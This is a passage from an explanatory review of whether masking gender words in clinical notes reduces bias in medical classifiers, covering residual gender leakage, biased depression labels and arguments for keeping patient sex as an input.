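People who say that masking hides bias often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that a probe can still predict gender from the masked text, that the classifier uses this information, and that its use harms someone.

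If 30% of the men in the "husband" example were labelled depressed, the same share as the women, the word would appear in 21% of the notes with the label and 21% of those without it, so its factor would be 1. A probe could still use "husband" to predict gender, but the word would not affect the classifier's output.

A neural network can also contain information that it makes little use of. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues erased properties that a probe could read from BERT's internal representation, then checked whether BERT became worse at predicting words. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet erasing that information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 94%, while erasing broad word classes, such as noun and verb, cut it to 62%. Across six properties, the probe's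 accuracy did not correlate with how much BERT depended on the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same overall result. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that being extractable is necessary for a property to be used, but not sufficient.

Evidence that a classifier uses the remaining gender information therefore has to come from an intervention or from the classifier's behaviour. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, without pronouns, their neural network gave more attention to "women" when predicting occupations, so it may have used the word in place of the pronouns. Attention weights are only indirect evidence, though, because they don't show how the prediction would change without the word.

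*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence against the critics. The researchers trained Mistral NeMo, a language model with 12 billion parameters, to reproduce nurses' urgency scores on American emergency records. The model rated men as slightly more urgent than women, by 0.033 points on average. After the researchers neutralised the notes, dropped the sex field and retrained the model, the difference was 0.0005 points, and agreement with the nurses did not fall. Any remaining proxies for sex had almost no effect on the average score. However, an equal average doesn't show that the model makes equally many mistakes about women and men, which the researchers did not measure in this test.

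A classifier can also use gender without harming anybody. De-Arteaga and colleagues' network gave weight to "women" even for occupations with little or no error gap. In Orgad and colleagues' occupation task, the amount of extractable gender information explained only about 5% of the variation in the total true positive rate gap. In their other task, matching pronouns to the people they refer to, it explained about 80%. Whether leakage is a useful warning sign seems to depend heavily on the task.

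Even a demonstrated effect on predictions may not harm patients. On French emergency records, Guerra-Adames and colleagues found their model was about 1.1 percentage points more likely to give the female version of a record the less urgent score. They decline to call this harm, partly because nobody had linked the shifts to waiting times or outcomes, and partly because rating a patient as too urgent is often a deliberate safety margin. An extra flag for depression could also lead to either a helpful conversation or an unnecessary prescription.

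### Errors in the recorded diagnoses

The critics' most serious objection is that masking doesn't correct label bias. Even if it removes every trace of gender from the notes, it leaves the recorded diagnoses unchanged.

There is good reason to doubt recorded diagnoses of depression. In *Is the diagnosis and treatment of depression gender-biased?*, Bacigalupe, Martín and colleagues (2024) studied 2,941 people aged 60 or over in Stockholm. The national patient register contained a diagnosis of depression for 9.7% of the women and 6.0% of the men. The researchers also derived their own diagnoses from clinical interviews, without knowing the participants' sex, and found almost no difference: 5.2% of the women and 4.5% of the men had depression. Women were 44% more likely to have a diagnosis in the register than men of the same age with the same symptoms and use of health services.

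The Swedish figures are stronger evidence of overdiagnosis in women than of underdiagnosis in men. Among people whom the researchers did not consider depressed, 7.8% of women and 4.6% of men had a diagnosis in the register. Among those they did consider depressed, 56% of the women and 65% of the men had no diagnosis in the register, but there were only 49 such men, so the difference could be due to chance. The register covered five years and the interview a single point in time, so some of the apparent overdiagnosis may be past depression. In a Chilean survey, *Gender differences in positive screen for depression and diagnosis among older adults*, 34% of the women who screened positive had received a diagnosis, compared with 19% of the men.

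Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of women and 30% of men are depressed, but doctors record only half of the men's cases. As before, early waking affects 60% of depressed people and 20% of others. In each group of 1,000, that makes 320 people with the symptom, of whom 180 (56%) are depressed. The records show 180 such women but only 90 such men:

| Share depressed among patients with early waking | Women | Men |
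|---|---|---|
| True share | 56% | 56% |
| Learned from the records, with pronouns | 56% | 28% |
| Learned from the records, with no sign of gender | 42% | 42% |

Perfect masking spreads the error evenly between men and women, which helps the men and harms the women but gives neither group the correct score. If "husband" remains in the notes at the rates given earlier, the scores separate again, to 55% for notes with the word and 39% for notes without it.

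Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, express the general rule as a formula:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) p(a | x), summed over the groups a

The prediction is a weighted average of what the records imply for each group, and the weights depend on how clearly the input x reveals the group. The researchers tested this on medical images by relabelling 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. Accuracy did not fall significantly when a probe could barely identify the group, as with sex in retinal photographs. The mislabelled group lost the most accuracy when the group was obvious, as with sex in chest X-rays. This partly supports masking, because an underdiagnosed group can benefit from the other group's more accurate labels if masking really makes gender hard to detect.

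That defence fails when the bias is also tied to symptoms. If doctors tend to miss depression in irritable patients, most of them men, the classifier learns, even without information about gender, that irritability is not a sign of depression. Isley and colleagues describe the same problem in admissions, where biased scores can lower the weight given to a legitimate qualification that more women have. Finding the men whom doctors missed requires a better diagnosis, such as a clinical interview scored without knowledge of the patient's sex.

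## The argument for keeping the patient's sex in the text

Some researchers argue for keeping the patient's sex in the text because it is evidence about what may be wrong. Lower abdominal pain in a 25-year-old could mean an ectopic pregnancy if the patient is female and a twisted testicle if the patient is male. On this view, a fair classifier predicts equally well for women and men, and it may need the patient's sex to do so. Supporters of masking and the critics who say it hides bias both tend to think a classifier would be better off without information about gender.

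Sex matters even for illnesses that both sexes get. Women account for at least 99% of breast cancer cases, according to *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models*. In *Gender-sensitive word embeddings for healthcare*, Agmon, Gillis and colleagues (2022) report that 9% of men and 4.5% of women at Maccabi, a large Israeli healthcare provider, have coronary heart disease. Sex also affects treatment. Women clear the sleeping drug zolpidem more slowly than men, so it can impair their driving the next day. Agmon and colleagues conclude that gender "can and should be used" in diagnosis and prescribing. Yet *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) describes a growing trend to remove demographic variables from clinical prediction models.

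### What a model loses without sex

Suppose the recorded depression rates in the naive Bayes example, 30% for women and 15% for men, are true and also hold where the classifier is used. Then the scores with pronouns are correct for patients who report early waking, at 56% for a woman and 35% for a man. The masked score of 47% is too low for the woman and too high for the man.

The masked score is the weighted average from Jones and Glocker's formula. In the example, 320 women and 260 men report early waking, so it is 0.55 × 0.56 + 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.47. Subtracting this average from the women's true risk gives the error for women:

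p(y | x, w) − p(y | x) = p(m | x) × [p(y | x, w) − p(y | x, m)]

The more men there are among the patients with a given text, the less accurate the masked score is for women, and vice versa. If men made up 90% of the patients with early waking, the masked score would be 37%, which is about 2 points too high for men and 19 points too low for women.

The error disappears if the two risks are equal or if the text reveals the patient's sex anyway. Proxies, which critics of masking regard as a leak, therefore reduce this error, though unevenly. In the earlier "husband" example, a woman whose note contained the word scored 55%, which is nearly right, while a woman whose note didn't contain it scored 44%.

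The best illustration with real data concerns race and ethnicity, not sex. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 American adults from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity. They assumed that screening benefits anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. The model without race and ethnicity would have denied screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients despite an expected benefit, and screened about 9% of White patients even though the expected drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

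Leaving out sex can matter much less. *Inferring and predicting Fried physical frailty phenotype deficits* (2025), a study of frailty in older people, found that sex had only small effects, mostly slight shifts in the calibration curves.

### If the recorded rates are wrong

The conclusion reverses if the rates of 30% and 15% reflect underdiagnosis of men. In the earlier illustration, where doctors recorded only half of the men's cases, the correct score for early waking was 56% for both sexes. Perfect masking gave both sexes 42%, while leaving the pronouns in gave men 28%. At a threshold of 40%, the classifier with pronouns would miss all 180 depressed men with early waking, and the masked one would miss none. But at a threshold of 50%, the masked classifier would miss those men and 180 depressed women.

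The recorded rates are the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from them whether to keep sex or remove it. Removing it may not help much. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated a disease that doctors tested for less often in one group. They then divided the number of cases that would occur in that group under equal testing by the number each model predicted. The ratio, which should be 1, was 1.34 for a model that used group membership and 1.30 for one that didn't, so both underestimated the group's risk by a similar amount.

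Their own method keeps the effect of group membership on the disease but removes its effect on testing. Groups that doctors test less often tend to be diagnosed later, so the method uses the stage of disease at diagnosis, along with test results, to estimate who would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested everyone as often as the best-monitored group. A model trained on these corrected labels reached a ratio of 1.01 in the simulation.

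Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 people in the UK. The odds of a urine test were about 31% lower for women than for otherwise similar men. Dropping sex, ethnicity and deprivation from the prediction model again made almost no difference. For people without diabetes, the ratio was 1.55 either way, compared with 1.01 after correction. The real-data result is weaker evidence than the simulation because the researchers judged all three models against labels that their own method had corrected. Diabetes also affected testing far more than sex did.

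### Adding knowledge about women

Agmon and colleagues tried to improve predictions for female patients by giving models better medical knowledge about women. They trained word embeddings on abstracts of clinical trials, many of which had enrolled too few women. Women made up 51% of Maccabi's patients with liver cirrhosis, for example, but only 30% of participants in trials that mention the disease.

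In the 2022 study, researchers matched 16,772 abstracts with the number of women in each trial. To train the weighted embeddings, they dropped trials without women and used each remaining abstract once if the trial had up to 10 women, ten times if it had up to 100, and twenty times if it had more. They trained the baseline embeddings on every abstract once. On one task, predicting which pairs of diseases tend to occur together in women, the weighted embeddings had an AUROC of 0.86 and the baseline 0.81. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. For predicting unplanned returns to intensive care, the weighted embeddings scored 0.69 for women and the baseline 0.67.

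Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024), in *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*, made use of newer trials including more women. Their model, TeDi-BERT, is a very small BERT trained on trial abstracts. A second network learns to distinguish abstracts from 2010–2013 from those from 2016–2018, while the training procedure adjusts the embeddings to make this harder. This makes the embeddings of older trials more like those of newer ones. The comparison model was an ordinary BERT of the same size, trained on trial abstracts from 2010 to 2018.

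Both studies tested their embeddings on MIMIC-III:

| Task and measure | New embeddings | Women: baseline → new | Men: baseline → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of hospital stay, average error in days | Weighted by number of women | 4.66 → 4.59 | 4.64 → 4.60 |
| Length of hospital stay, average error in days | TeDi-BERT | 4.62 → 4.56 | 4.60 → 4.54 |
| Return to intensive care, AUROC | TeDi-BERT | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.64 → 0.66 |

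The gains are statistically significant but small. An improvement of 0.07 days is less than two hours. TeDi-BERT improved predictions for men as much as for women, so the difference between them stayed the same. It's good news that predictions for women can improve without getting worse for men, but these comparisons don't show what happens when a model no longer receives the patient's sex, because both versions in the 2022 study received it as a separate input.

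The 2024 study comes closer by testing Null It Out, a method that removes gender information from embeddings. After the researchers applied it to the ordinary medical BERT, a probe's accuracy at telling "feminine" from "masculine" disease and drug names fell from 93% to 37%. Predictions got worse on both tasks, and for length of stay they were worse than those of a BERT with no medical training. Agmon and colleagues take this to confirm that gender carries valuable clinical information. They acknowledge that the method may have damaged other meanings in the embeddings, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of simply deleting pronouns.

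### Accurate scores first, fair decisions second

In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue on theoretical grounds that models should use group membership, because a preference for fairness should change how people use a prediction but not the prediction itself. Their example was race in college admissions, but the same reasoning applies to sex in medicine. The developer first uses sex to estimate each patient's risk as accurately as possible, and can then set different thresholds for women and men. If the model leaves out sex, it gives the same score to patients with different risks, and no single threshold can then separate them.

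Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove a related result. Suppose the developer wants to limit the difference between the shares of women and men that a classifier flags. The most accurate rule has the form:

flag if P(Y=1 | x, a) ≥ tₐ

Here a is the patient's sex and tₐ is the risk threshold for that sex. The rule flags the highest-risk patients of each sex. Any other rule that flags the same share of each sex must replace some higher-risk patients with lower-risk ones. A classifier that can't use sex directly is therefore at best equally accurate.

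In a hiring simulation by Lipton and colleagues, past employers had hired on work experience alone, and men had more experience and shorter hair than women. A classifier trained to hire women and men at nearly equal rates without seeing their sex did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired some less experienced men with long hair. Similarly, a masked depression classifier that had to flag more men could favour notes containing "wife", which would not help single men with the same symptoms.

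The proof assumes that the developer knows the true risks, and Lipton and colleagues leave biased labels as an open problem. The proof also doesn't directly cover equal true positive rates.

### When adding sex makes predictions worse

Giving a model more information can make it less accurate for some patients. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, added sex and age group to a logistic regression that screened 1,152 people for sleep apnoea. On the training data, the overall error rate fell from 20.4% to 19.4%, but the error rate rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Similar effects appeared in the test data.

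One cause is that a simple model adds the same amount to every woman's score. In an invented example from the paper, all young men and old women are ill, and all young women and old men are healthy. A model without sex and age classifies everybody as healthy and is wrong about 50 of 101 people. The best linear model with sex and age is wrong about only 24, but these include all the young women, whom the first model classified correctly. A word-count classifier with a single weight for "she" has the same limitation.

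Suriyakumar and colleagues tested six clinical datasets, five of them with sex as an attribute. In four of the six, the standard model with group attributes made more errors for at least one group than it would have if it had ignored that group's attributes or treated its members as another group, and the difference was statistically significant. Training a separate model for each group fixed this in some datasets and made it worse in others. They therefore recommend training one extra model without the attributes and comparing the error rates group by group.

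### Correct scores and unequal care

Even perfectly calibrated scores can lead to unequal care. If the rates of 30% and 15% are true, every score from the classifier with pronouns is correct, but at a threshold of 50% it still has the error gap of 60 percentage points mentioned earlier. *Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model* (2023) reports that a model that detects glaucoma from images similarly missed more cases in women, among whom the disease was less common.

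Chohlas-Wood and colleagues defend such gaps in diabetes screening. If the scores were accurate and every patient faced the same threshold, screening would miss 1.7% of White patients and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients who have diabetes. Equalising these rates would mean screening White patients who have little to gain and turning away Asian patients who would benefit. This is a good argument when there is enough screening for everyone above the threshold.

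The argument is weaker for a score that decides urgency, because patients in an emergency department compete for the same doctors. A man could wait longer than a woman with the same complaint because other men with that complaint are less often ill. Urgency also depends on the harm from missing an illness, not only on its probability. Men die by suicide more often than women in most countries, so a man with a 35% chance of depression may need help as urgently as a woman with a 56% chance. Separate thresholds could correct for that, but they would require the hospital to treat women and men differently by explicit rule.

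A language model may also use a patient's sex for more than base rates. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) had models summarise male and female versions of the same care records for 617 older people. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such differences.

### A test for choosing

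Whether to keep sex depends on whether the difference between women and men is causal, stable and measured without label bias.

A difference between women and men is causal if it comes from their biology or their lives rather than from how someone collected the data. For example, women's slower clearance of zolpidem is a causal difference. If a dataset has a surplus of depressed women because a hospital took its women's notes from a mood disorder clinic, that difference comes from the data collection.

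A stable sex difference holds both in the training data and where the classifier will be used. Agmon and colleagues compared Maccabi's Israeli records with an American survey, and coronary heart disease was much more common in men in both. Asthma was more common in women in the American survey (15.2% against 11.4% in men) but slightly more common in men in the Israeli records (15.6% against 14.6% in women). A classifier that learned from the American data that asthma is more common in women would be wrong in Israel.

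Checking for label bias requires a measurement that doesn't depend on who sees a doctor or whom doctors suspect of being ill. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues could use blood tests that the survey gave to all participants. A model they trained only on doctors' diagnoses underestimated diabetes in every group, especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though it included race and ethnicity as inputs. For depression, the Stockholm study found a large sex difference in the register but almost none in interviews scored without knowledge of the patient's sex, so recorded depression rates like those would fail this check.

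If a difference passes on all three counts, the developer should keep the patient's sex as an input, subject to the group-by-group comparison that Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend. The developer can supply it in a separate field and still mask pronouns in the notes, which avoids whatever a pretrained model associates with "she". If the difference comes from data collection or doesn't hold elsewhere, masking is the safer choice. If the labels are biased, the developer needs better labels or a correction for unequal testing, whether or not the notes mention sex.

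## How much gender and medical information is left in masked clinical text

Masking can work as intended only if developers can delete the signs of a patient's gender without deleting evidence of illness. Pronouns contain almost no medical information, so deleting them should do little harm. But words such as "prostate" and "hysterectomy" indicate both gender and medical history.

Minot and colleagues measured how much gender and medical information overlap in patient notes. They deleted gendered words in stages, and at each stage they trained one classifier to predict the patient's gender and others to predict diagnoses. If masking works, the gender classifier should fail while the diagnosis classifiers perform about as well as before.

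### Ranking words by gender

The researchers used two collections of hospital documents. They took nursing notes, physicians' notes and discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, using only patients with at least three documents. The other collection, n2c2, has about 1,300 documents from a 2014 competition in removing patients' identities. It had no gender labels, so the researchers added them. They deleted numbers and dates from both collections, partly because a high body weight can suggest that the patient is a man.

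For MIMIC-III, the researchers started from the word scores introduced earlier, which compare a word's frequency rank in the notes about women (r₁) with its rank in the notes about men (r₂). The rest of the procedure has three steps:

1. Add up the scores of all words. The total is the rank-turbulence divergence between the two sets of notes: D = ((α+1)/α) × Σ | 1/r₁^α − 1/r₂^α |^(1/(α+1)). With α = 1/3, the factor in front is 4 and the outer exponent is 3/4.
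2. Starting with the highest score, go down the list until the words account for 10% of D, and replace each of them with a space in every note.
3. Train and test the classifiers on what remains, then repeat with 20% of D, 30% and so on.

The published ranks of individual words show what the score rewards (ranks rounded):

| Word | Rank in women's notes | Rank in men's notes | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|---|
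| wife | 5,545 | 246 | 0.73 |
| husband | 495 | 5,114 | 0.53 |
| prostate | 9,436 | 1,577 | 0.35 |
| hypothyroidism | 1,240 | 2,920 | 0.24 |
| daughter | 463 | 802 | 0.23 |
| coronary | 560 | 349 | 0.22 |
| grandmother | 6,090 | 7,643 | 0.06 |

Medical and family words are mixed together from the top of the list, and "hypothyroidism" scores slightly higher than "daughter". With pronouns and titles left out, "wife" is first and "husband" fourth, but the top ten also includes "prostate", "breast", "ovarian" and "uterine". Next come Flomax (a prostate drug), hypothyroidism, osteoporosis, the abbreviation for lupus, and CIWA (a scale nurses use to assess alcohol withdrawal). "Coronary" is 18th. The first 10% of D covers 268 words, so even the lightest stage of deletion removes all of these. Deleting CIWA would take away one of the best pieces of evidence for a classifier that detects alcohol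 misuse.

Ranking gendered words from the notes still has an advantage over using a list from a language model. "Grandmother" is the fourth most gendered word in BERT's embeddings but only 3,517th in the notes, since patients of either sex can have a grandmother. Flomax is 11th in the notes and 10,891st in BERT. A developer who deletes the words closest to "he" and "she" in the embeddings would therefore delete "grandmother" and leave Flomax in the text.

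Minot and colleagues ranked the words before separating training notes from test notes, so the list was fitted partly to the notes they later tested it on. This matters little for common words such as "wife", but for rare words it could make the deletion look more effective than it would be on new notes.

### What remains after deleting pronouns

On the n2c2 documents, Minot and colleagues tried the simpler approach of deleting a short hand-picked list of pronouns, titles and nouns such as "woman", "boy" and "gentleman". They describe the list as 20 words, but the one in their supplement has 18. They then predicted gender with BERT and with Clinical BERT, a version trained further on hospital notes.

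| Gender prediction on n2c2 notes (MCC) | BERT | Clinical BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gender words intact, no fine-tuning | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gender words intact, one epoch | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Hand-picked words deleted, one epoch | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Hand-picked words deleted, ten epochs | 0.88 | 0.56 |

After one epoch of training on the masked notes, neither model predicted gender better than chance. After ten epochs on the same text, BERT had recovered nearly all of the performance it had before masking. Its MCC of 0.88 corresponds to about 94% accuracy if the two genders are equally common and the errors fall evenly on both. BERT could learn to use the pronouns almost immediately, but without them it needed more training to find other clues. An audit that stopped after one epoch would have missed the gender information left in the notes.

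But the figure of 0.88 probably overstates how much gender is left in the medical content. The hand-picked list didn't include "husband" or "wife", which are among the strongest clues in MIMIC-III. It also omitted the abbreviations "f" and "m", which appear in almost every MIMIC-III note as part of the patient's basic details. If the n2c2 notes contain them too, BERT may have relied on explicit gender words that the list missed. The experiment is good evidence against short word lists, but weaker evidence that masking in general fails.

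### Deleting 268 words

The longer list removed much more of the gender information. On MIMIC-III, the gender classifier's MCC fell from above 0.9 on the intact notes to about 0.2, or roughly 60% correct answers, after the researchers deleted the 268 most gendered words. Deleting more words had little effect until the deleted words accounted for nearly 80% of the divergence, when the MCC fell to about zero.

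There are two reasons to treat 0.2 as a minimum. Minot and colleagues don't report training their models for longer on these shortened notes, although longer training had completely changed the result on n2c2. Their models also read only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each document, and many hospital notes are longer than that. A model that read the whole note, or all the notes about one patient, could find more.

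Zero is also an unrealistic target for notes that are supposed to remain medically useful. Take the running example in which 30% of women and 15% of men have depression, and imagine a text that contains nothing except the correct diagnosis. A probe that guesses "woman" for every depressed patient and "man" for everyone else would be right about 300 of 1,000 women and 850 of 1,000 men:

MCC = (300×850 − 150×700) / √(450 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,550) = 0.18

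So the diagnosis alone reveals almost as much about gender as the classifier found in the notes without the 268 words. No masking method can reduce the leakage below that level and still let a classifier identify depression perfectly. Some leakage is unavoidable whenever an illness is more common in one sex and the text keeps the medical information.

### The cost for each diagnosis

For the ten most common diagnoses in MIMIC-III, Minot and colleagues fine-tuned Clinical BERT to tell patients with the condition from patients who had only some of the other nine. With the notes intact, performance was modest:

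| Diagnosis | Women among patients | MCC before deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary atherosclerosis | 35% | 0.67 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 43% | 0.53 |
| Diabetes | 43% | 0.53 |
| Congestive heart failure | 47% | 0.51 |
| High blood lipids | 41% | 0.46 |
| Acute respiratory failure | 46% | 0.43 |
| Acid reflux | 47% | 0.43 |
| High blood pressure | 45% | 0.41 |
| Acute kidney failure | 43% | 0.29 |
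| Urinary tract infection | 61% | 0.23 |

For six of the ten classifiers, performance didn't fall noticeably until the deleted words made up about 80% of the divergence. At the heaviest level of deletion, most classifiers had lost between 5% and 40% of their original MCC. A typical classifier's MCC would have dropped from 0.45 to between 0.43 and 0.27.

Only the classifier for urinary tract infections lost all its predictive power. Minot and colleagues suggest that anatomy may be the reason, since these infections present differently in women and men. Urinary tract infection is also the only one of the ten conditions with more women than men, which fits that explanation. But its classifier was the weakest to begin with, so its total loss was only 0.23. A 40% loss for coronary atherosclerosis would be larger, at 0.27.

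The researchers repeated the test with word-count classifiers for 123 diagnoses, after deleting the words that accounted for half of the divergence. Most classifiers were relatively unaffected, and the share of women among the patients did not predict which ones got worse. This is reassuring about masking in general, but less so about individual conditions. The hospital recorded two of MIMIC-III's more common diagnoses, an enlarged prostate and a history of prostate cancer, only in men, and "prostate" is one of the first words that masking deletes.

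These results support light masking, because deleting 268 words removed most of the gender signal and left performance on the common diagnoses almost unchanged. Heavy masking is hard to justify because it drastically shortened many notes and worsened performance on some diagnoses, while lowering the gender score only from about 0.2 to zero. The classifiers were also undemanding, as the researchers acknowledge, and masking may do more harm to a model that makes good use of detailed notes. Depression, the subject of many studies of masking, wasn't among the ten conditions.

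The experiment also doesn't show whether masking makes predictions fairer. Minot and colleagues did not report how true positive rates differed between women and men at any stage. The only single-sex score they give is an MCC of 0.48 for men with atrial fibrillation, both before and after the lightest deletion. Matching scores for women would not have settled the question, because a classifier can have the same MCC for both sexes and still miss a larger share of ill women than of ill men, as long as it raises fewer false alarms about women.

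### Letters about doctors

If the remaining clues in patient notes are mostly diseases and relatives, a text without either should reveal much less about gender. For comparison, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, studied 8,992 recommendation letters for doctors who had applied to train in anaesthesiology at an American hospital. The letters are about doctors, not patients, so they contain few clues from the subject's medical history.

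The researchers replaced names with placeholders and changed all male terms to female ones, so "he" became "she" and "brother" became "sister". They chose this over neutral words to keep the sentences grammatical. Then they trained three models to predict the applicant's gender: DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), RoBERTa and Llama 2 (a 2023 language model with 7 billion parameters).

Alexander and colleagues report an accuracy of up to 68% in their abstract but 61% to 63% in their detailed results. Neither result proves that the models detected gender. Since 69% of the letters were about men, always predicting "male" would be 69% accurate.

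The researchers therefore emphasise macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for women and men. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For women, precision is the share of "female" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of women the model identifies. A program that always answers "male" has an F1 of 0.82 for men and 0 for women, so its macro F1 is 0.41, compared with about 0.57 for DistilBERT.

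That comparison overstates DistilBERT's advantage, because a program can score higher than constant guessing without using the text. A program that answers "male" at random 69% of the time has an F1 of 0.69 for men and 0.31 for women, which gives a macro F1 of 0.50. DistilBERT scores about 0.07 higher than this random guessing, compared with 0.16 higher than constant guessing.

MCC avoids this problem, since any form of blind guessing scores about zero. For two classes it follows from macro precision P and macro recall R, which Alexander and colleagues report. When both are above 0.5:

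MCC = √((2P − 1)(2R − 1))

The results then look like this:

| Version of the letters (MCC for gender) | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names replaced, gender words intact | 1.00 | not tested | not tested |
| All gender words changed to female | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Strongest SHAP cues also masked | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Strongest TF-IDF cues also masked | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

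The second row shows weak but real leakage. DistilBERT answered "female" for 40% of the women and 26% of the men, a difference unlikely to be chance in a test set of about 900 letters. But part of it may come from how the researchers split the data. Applicants usually submit several letters, and a random split can put one in the training set and another in the test set. A model could then recognise the applicant by an unusual research project.

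For the last two rows, the researchers used two methods to find words that still indicated gender. SHAP estimates how much each word moved a model's prediction towards one answer. The other method compared TF-IDF scores in the letters for women and men. Words such as "delightful", "humanitarian" and "children" pointed to women, and "respectful", "humble" and "combat" to men. The researchers then masked the ten strongest nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender all at once and retrained the models.

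Removing the SHAP words made little difference to DistilBERT, and RoBERTa did slightly better without them. Only Llama 2 dropped to zero. Alexander and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the models had relied heavily on these cues. But Llama 2's accuracy of 69.0% and macro recall of 0.500 are exactly what a program would get by always answering "male". The other two models could still find some gender information in the letters, so Llama 2 probably defaulted to the majority answer when the signal became too faint for it to learn.

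The researchers also masked cues one at a time to see how often each changed DistilBERT's answer. Masking "leadership" changed the answer from male to female nine times and from female to male three times, so the model seems to have treated it as a male word. Yet "leadership" had a slightly higher TF-IDF score in the letters for women. The counts are small, but they illustrate why frequency lists are an unreliable guide to what a classifier uses. A word's effect can also change when it is combined with other words.

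Gender is much harder to predict from these letters (MCC 0.10 to 0.15) than from the n2c2 notes without pronouns. The comparison is rough because the texts, models and word lists all differ, but it suggests that the way doctors write about women and men is a minor source of leakage, and that most of the gender information in masked patient notes comes from illnesses, treatments and family.

### What human readers notice

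People can also guess gender from masked text. In *Is it possible to identify patient's sex when reading blinded illness narratives?* (Andersson, Salander and colleagues, 2008), 130 Swedish students of medicine and psychology each read about half of 81 letters in which cancer patients described how they received their diagnosis. The researchers had replaced "husband" and "wife" with "co-habiter" and "mother" and "father" with "parent". The students guessed each writer's sex from a first impression.

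The students guessed correctly 61.7% of the time, with 65.2% accuracy for men's letters and 58.0% for women's. This is an MCC of about 0.23. Male and female students did equally well, as did future doctors and future psychologists.

Accuracy varied widely between letters. All 61 students who read one long letter about feelings, friends and a "smooth and gentle" doctor correctly attributed it to a woman. Only 5 of 60 recognised that a woman had written two plain sentences about a cough and bleeding. The students expected women to write at length about emotions and men to write briefly about facts, and they were right when the patient fitted the stereotype. Women wrote all six of the letters that fewer than 30% of readers attributed correctly.

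Counting the guesses as votes raises accuracy to 73%, since more than half of the readers were right about 59 of the 81 letters. The letters therefore contained more information about sex than a typical reader found in them, just as the n2c2 notes contained more than BERT found in one epoch.

Readers also interpreted the same text differently depending on which gender they thought the writer was. They split almost evenly over one letter, which those who thought the writer was a woman called emotional and those who thought the writer was a man called factual. Masking a note may therefore just lead a human reader to replace the patient's recorded gender with a guess and still apply gender stereotypes.

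Blinding the letters removed a lot of medical information. Andersson and colleagues left out all 53 letters about breast cancer, more than a third of the 138 received, because they thought the references to mammography screening would be hard to disguise. They also removed or changed mentions of prostate and gynaecological symptoms, and dropped two more letters that they could not blind without distorting them. These changes were acceptable in a study of writing style, but a hospital that wanted to classify the letters by illness could not make them.

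A similar study of race suggests that doctors cannot reliably check masked notes. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from nursing notes at two American hospitals. Their best model could still tell Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.83 on MIMIC-III, while 42 physicians who read ten of the notes were right 54% of the time. The physicians said that about three quarters of their answers were complete guesses.

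The contrast between the model and the physicians is less dramatic than it looks. The researchers chose four notes that the model had classified correctly, four that it had got wrong and two that it was unsure about, so it would have done no better than the physicians on those ten. The model also usually had all of a patient's notes to work with. The survey does show that physicians often miss signs of race in a text.

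The clues to race were spread over many words, as the clues to gender were in the letters of recommendation. When Adam and colleagues removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUROC fell only to 0.73. Their redaction would also have removed medical information, because it deleted "black" and "white" wherever they occurred, which would include "black stools", a possible sign of internal bleeding, and "white blood cells".

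Adam and colleagues then simulated the harm such clues can do. In a balanced sample of 4,028 patients, they randomly assigned an invented condition to half. Among patients with the condition, they assigned treatment to White patients more often than to Black patients. They trained a word-count classifier to predict these decisions from the redacted notes and a field that recorded who had the condition. When the treatment rates differed by 10 percentage points, the classifier's recommendation rates differed by 3. When the treatment rates differed by 30 points, its recommendation rates differed by nearly 10. Redaction and the classifier's imperfect ability to infer race thus blocked about two thirds of the bias. The proportion could be quite different for gender, which earlier research cited by Adam and colleagues found easier to predict from MIMIC notes than race.

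### Exam questions and a language model

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained to predict gender. A large language model can make the same guess without any training on the notes. *Calibrated?* (2026) argues that removing identity markers from medical texts is insufficient partly because such models can infer them from narrative style or family history. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, tested this on 1,249 patient descriptions from medical exam questions. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for the sex of the people described, most of them patients:

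| Version of the exam questions | Characters changed | AUROC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Sex words intact | 0% | 0.89 |
| Listed words replaced by a placeholder | 2.4% | 0.74 |
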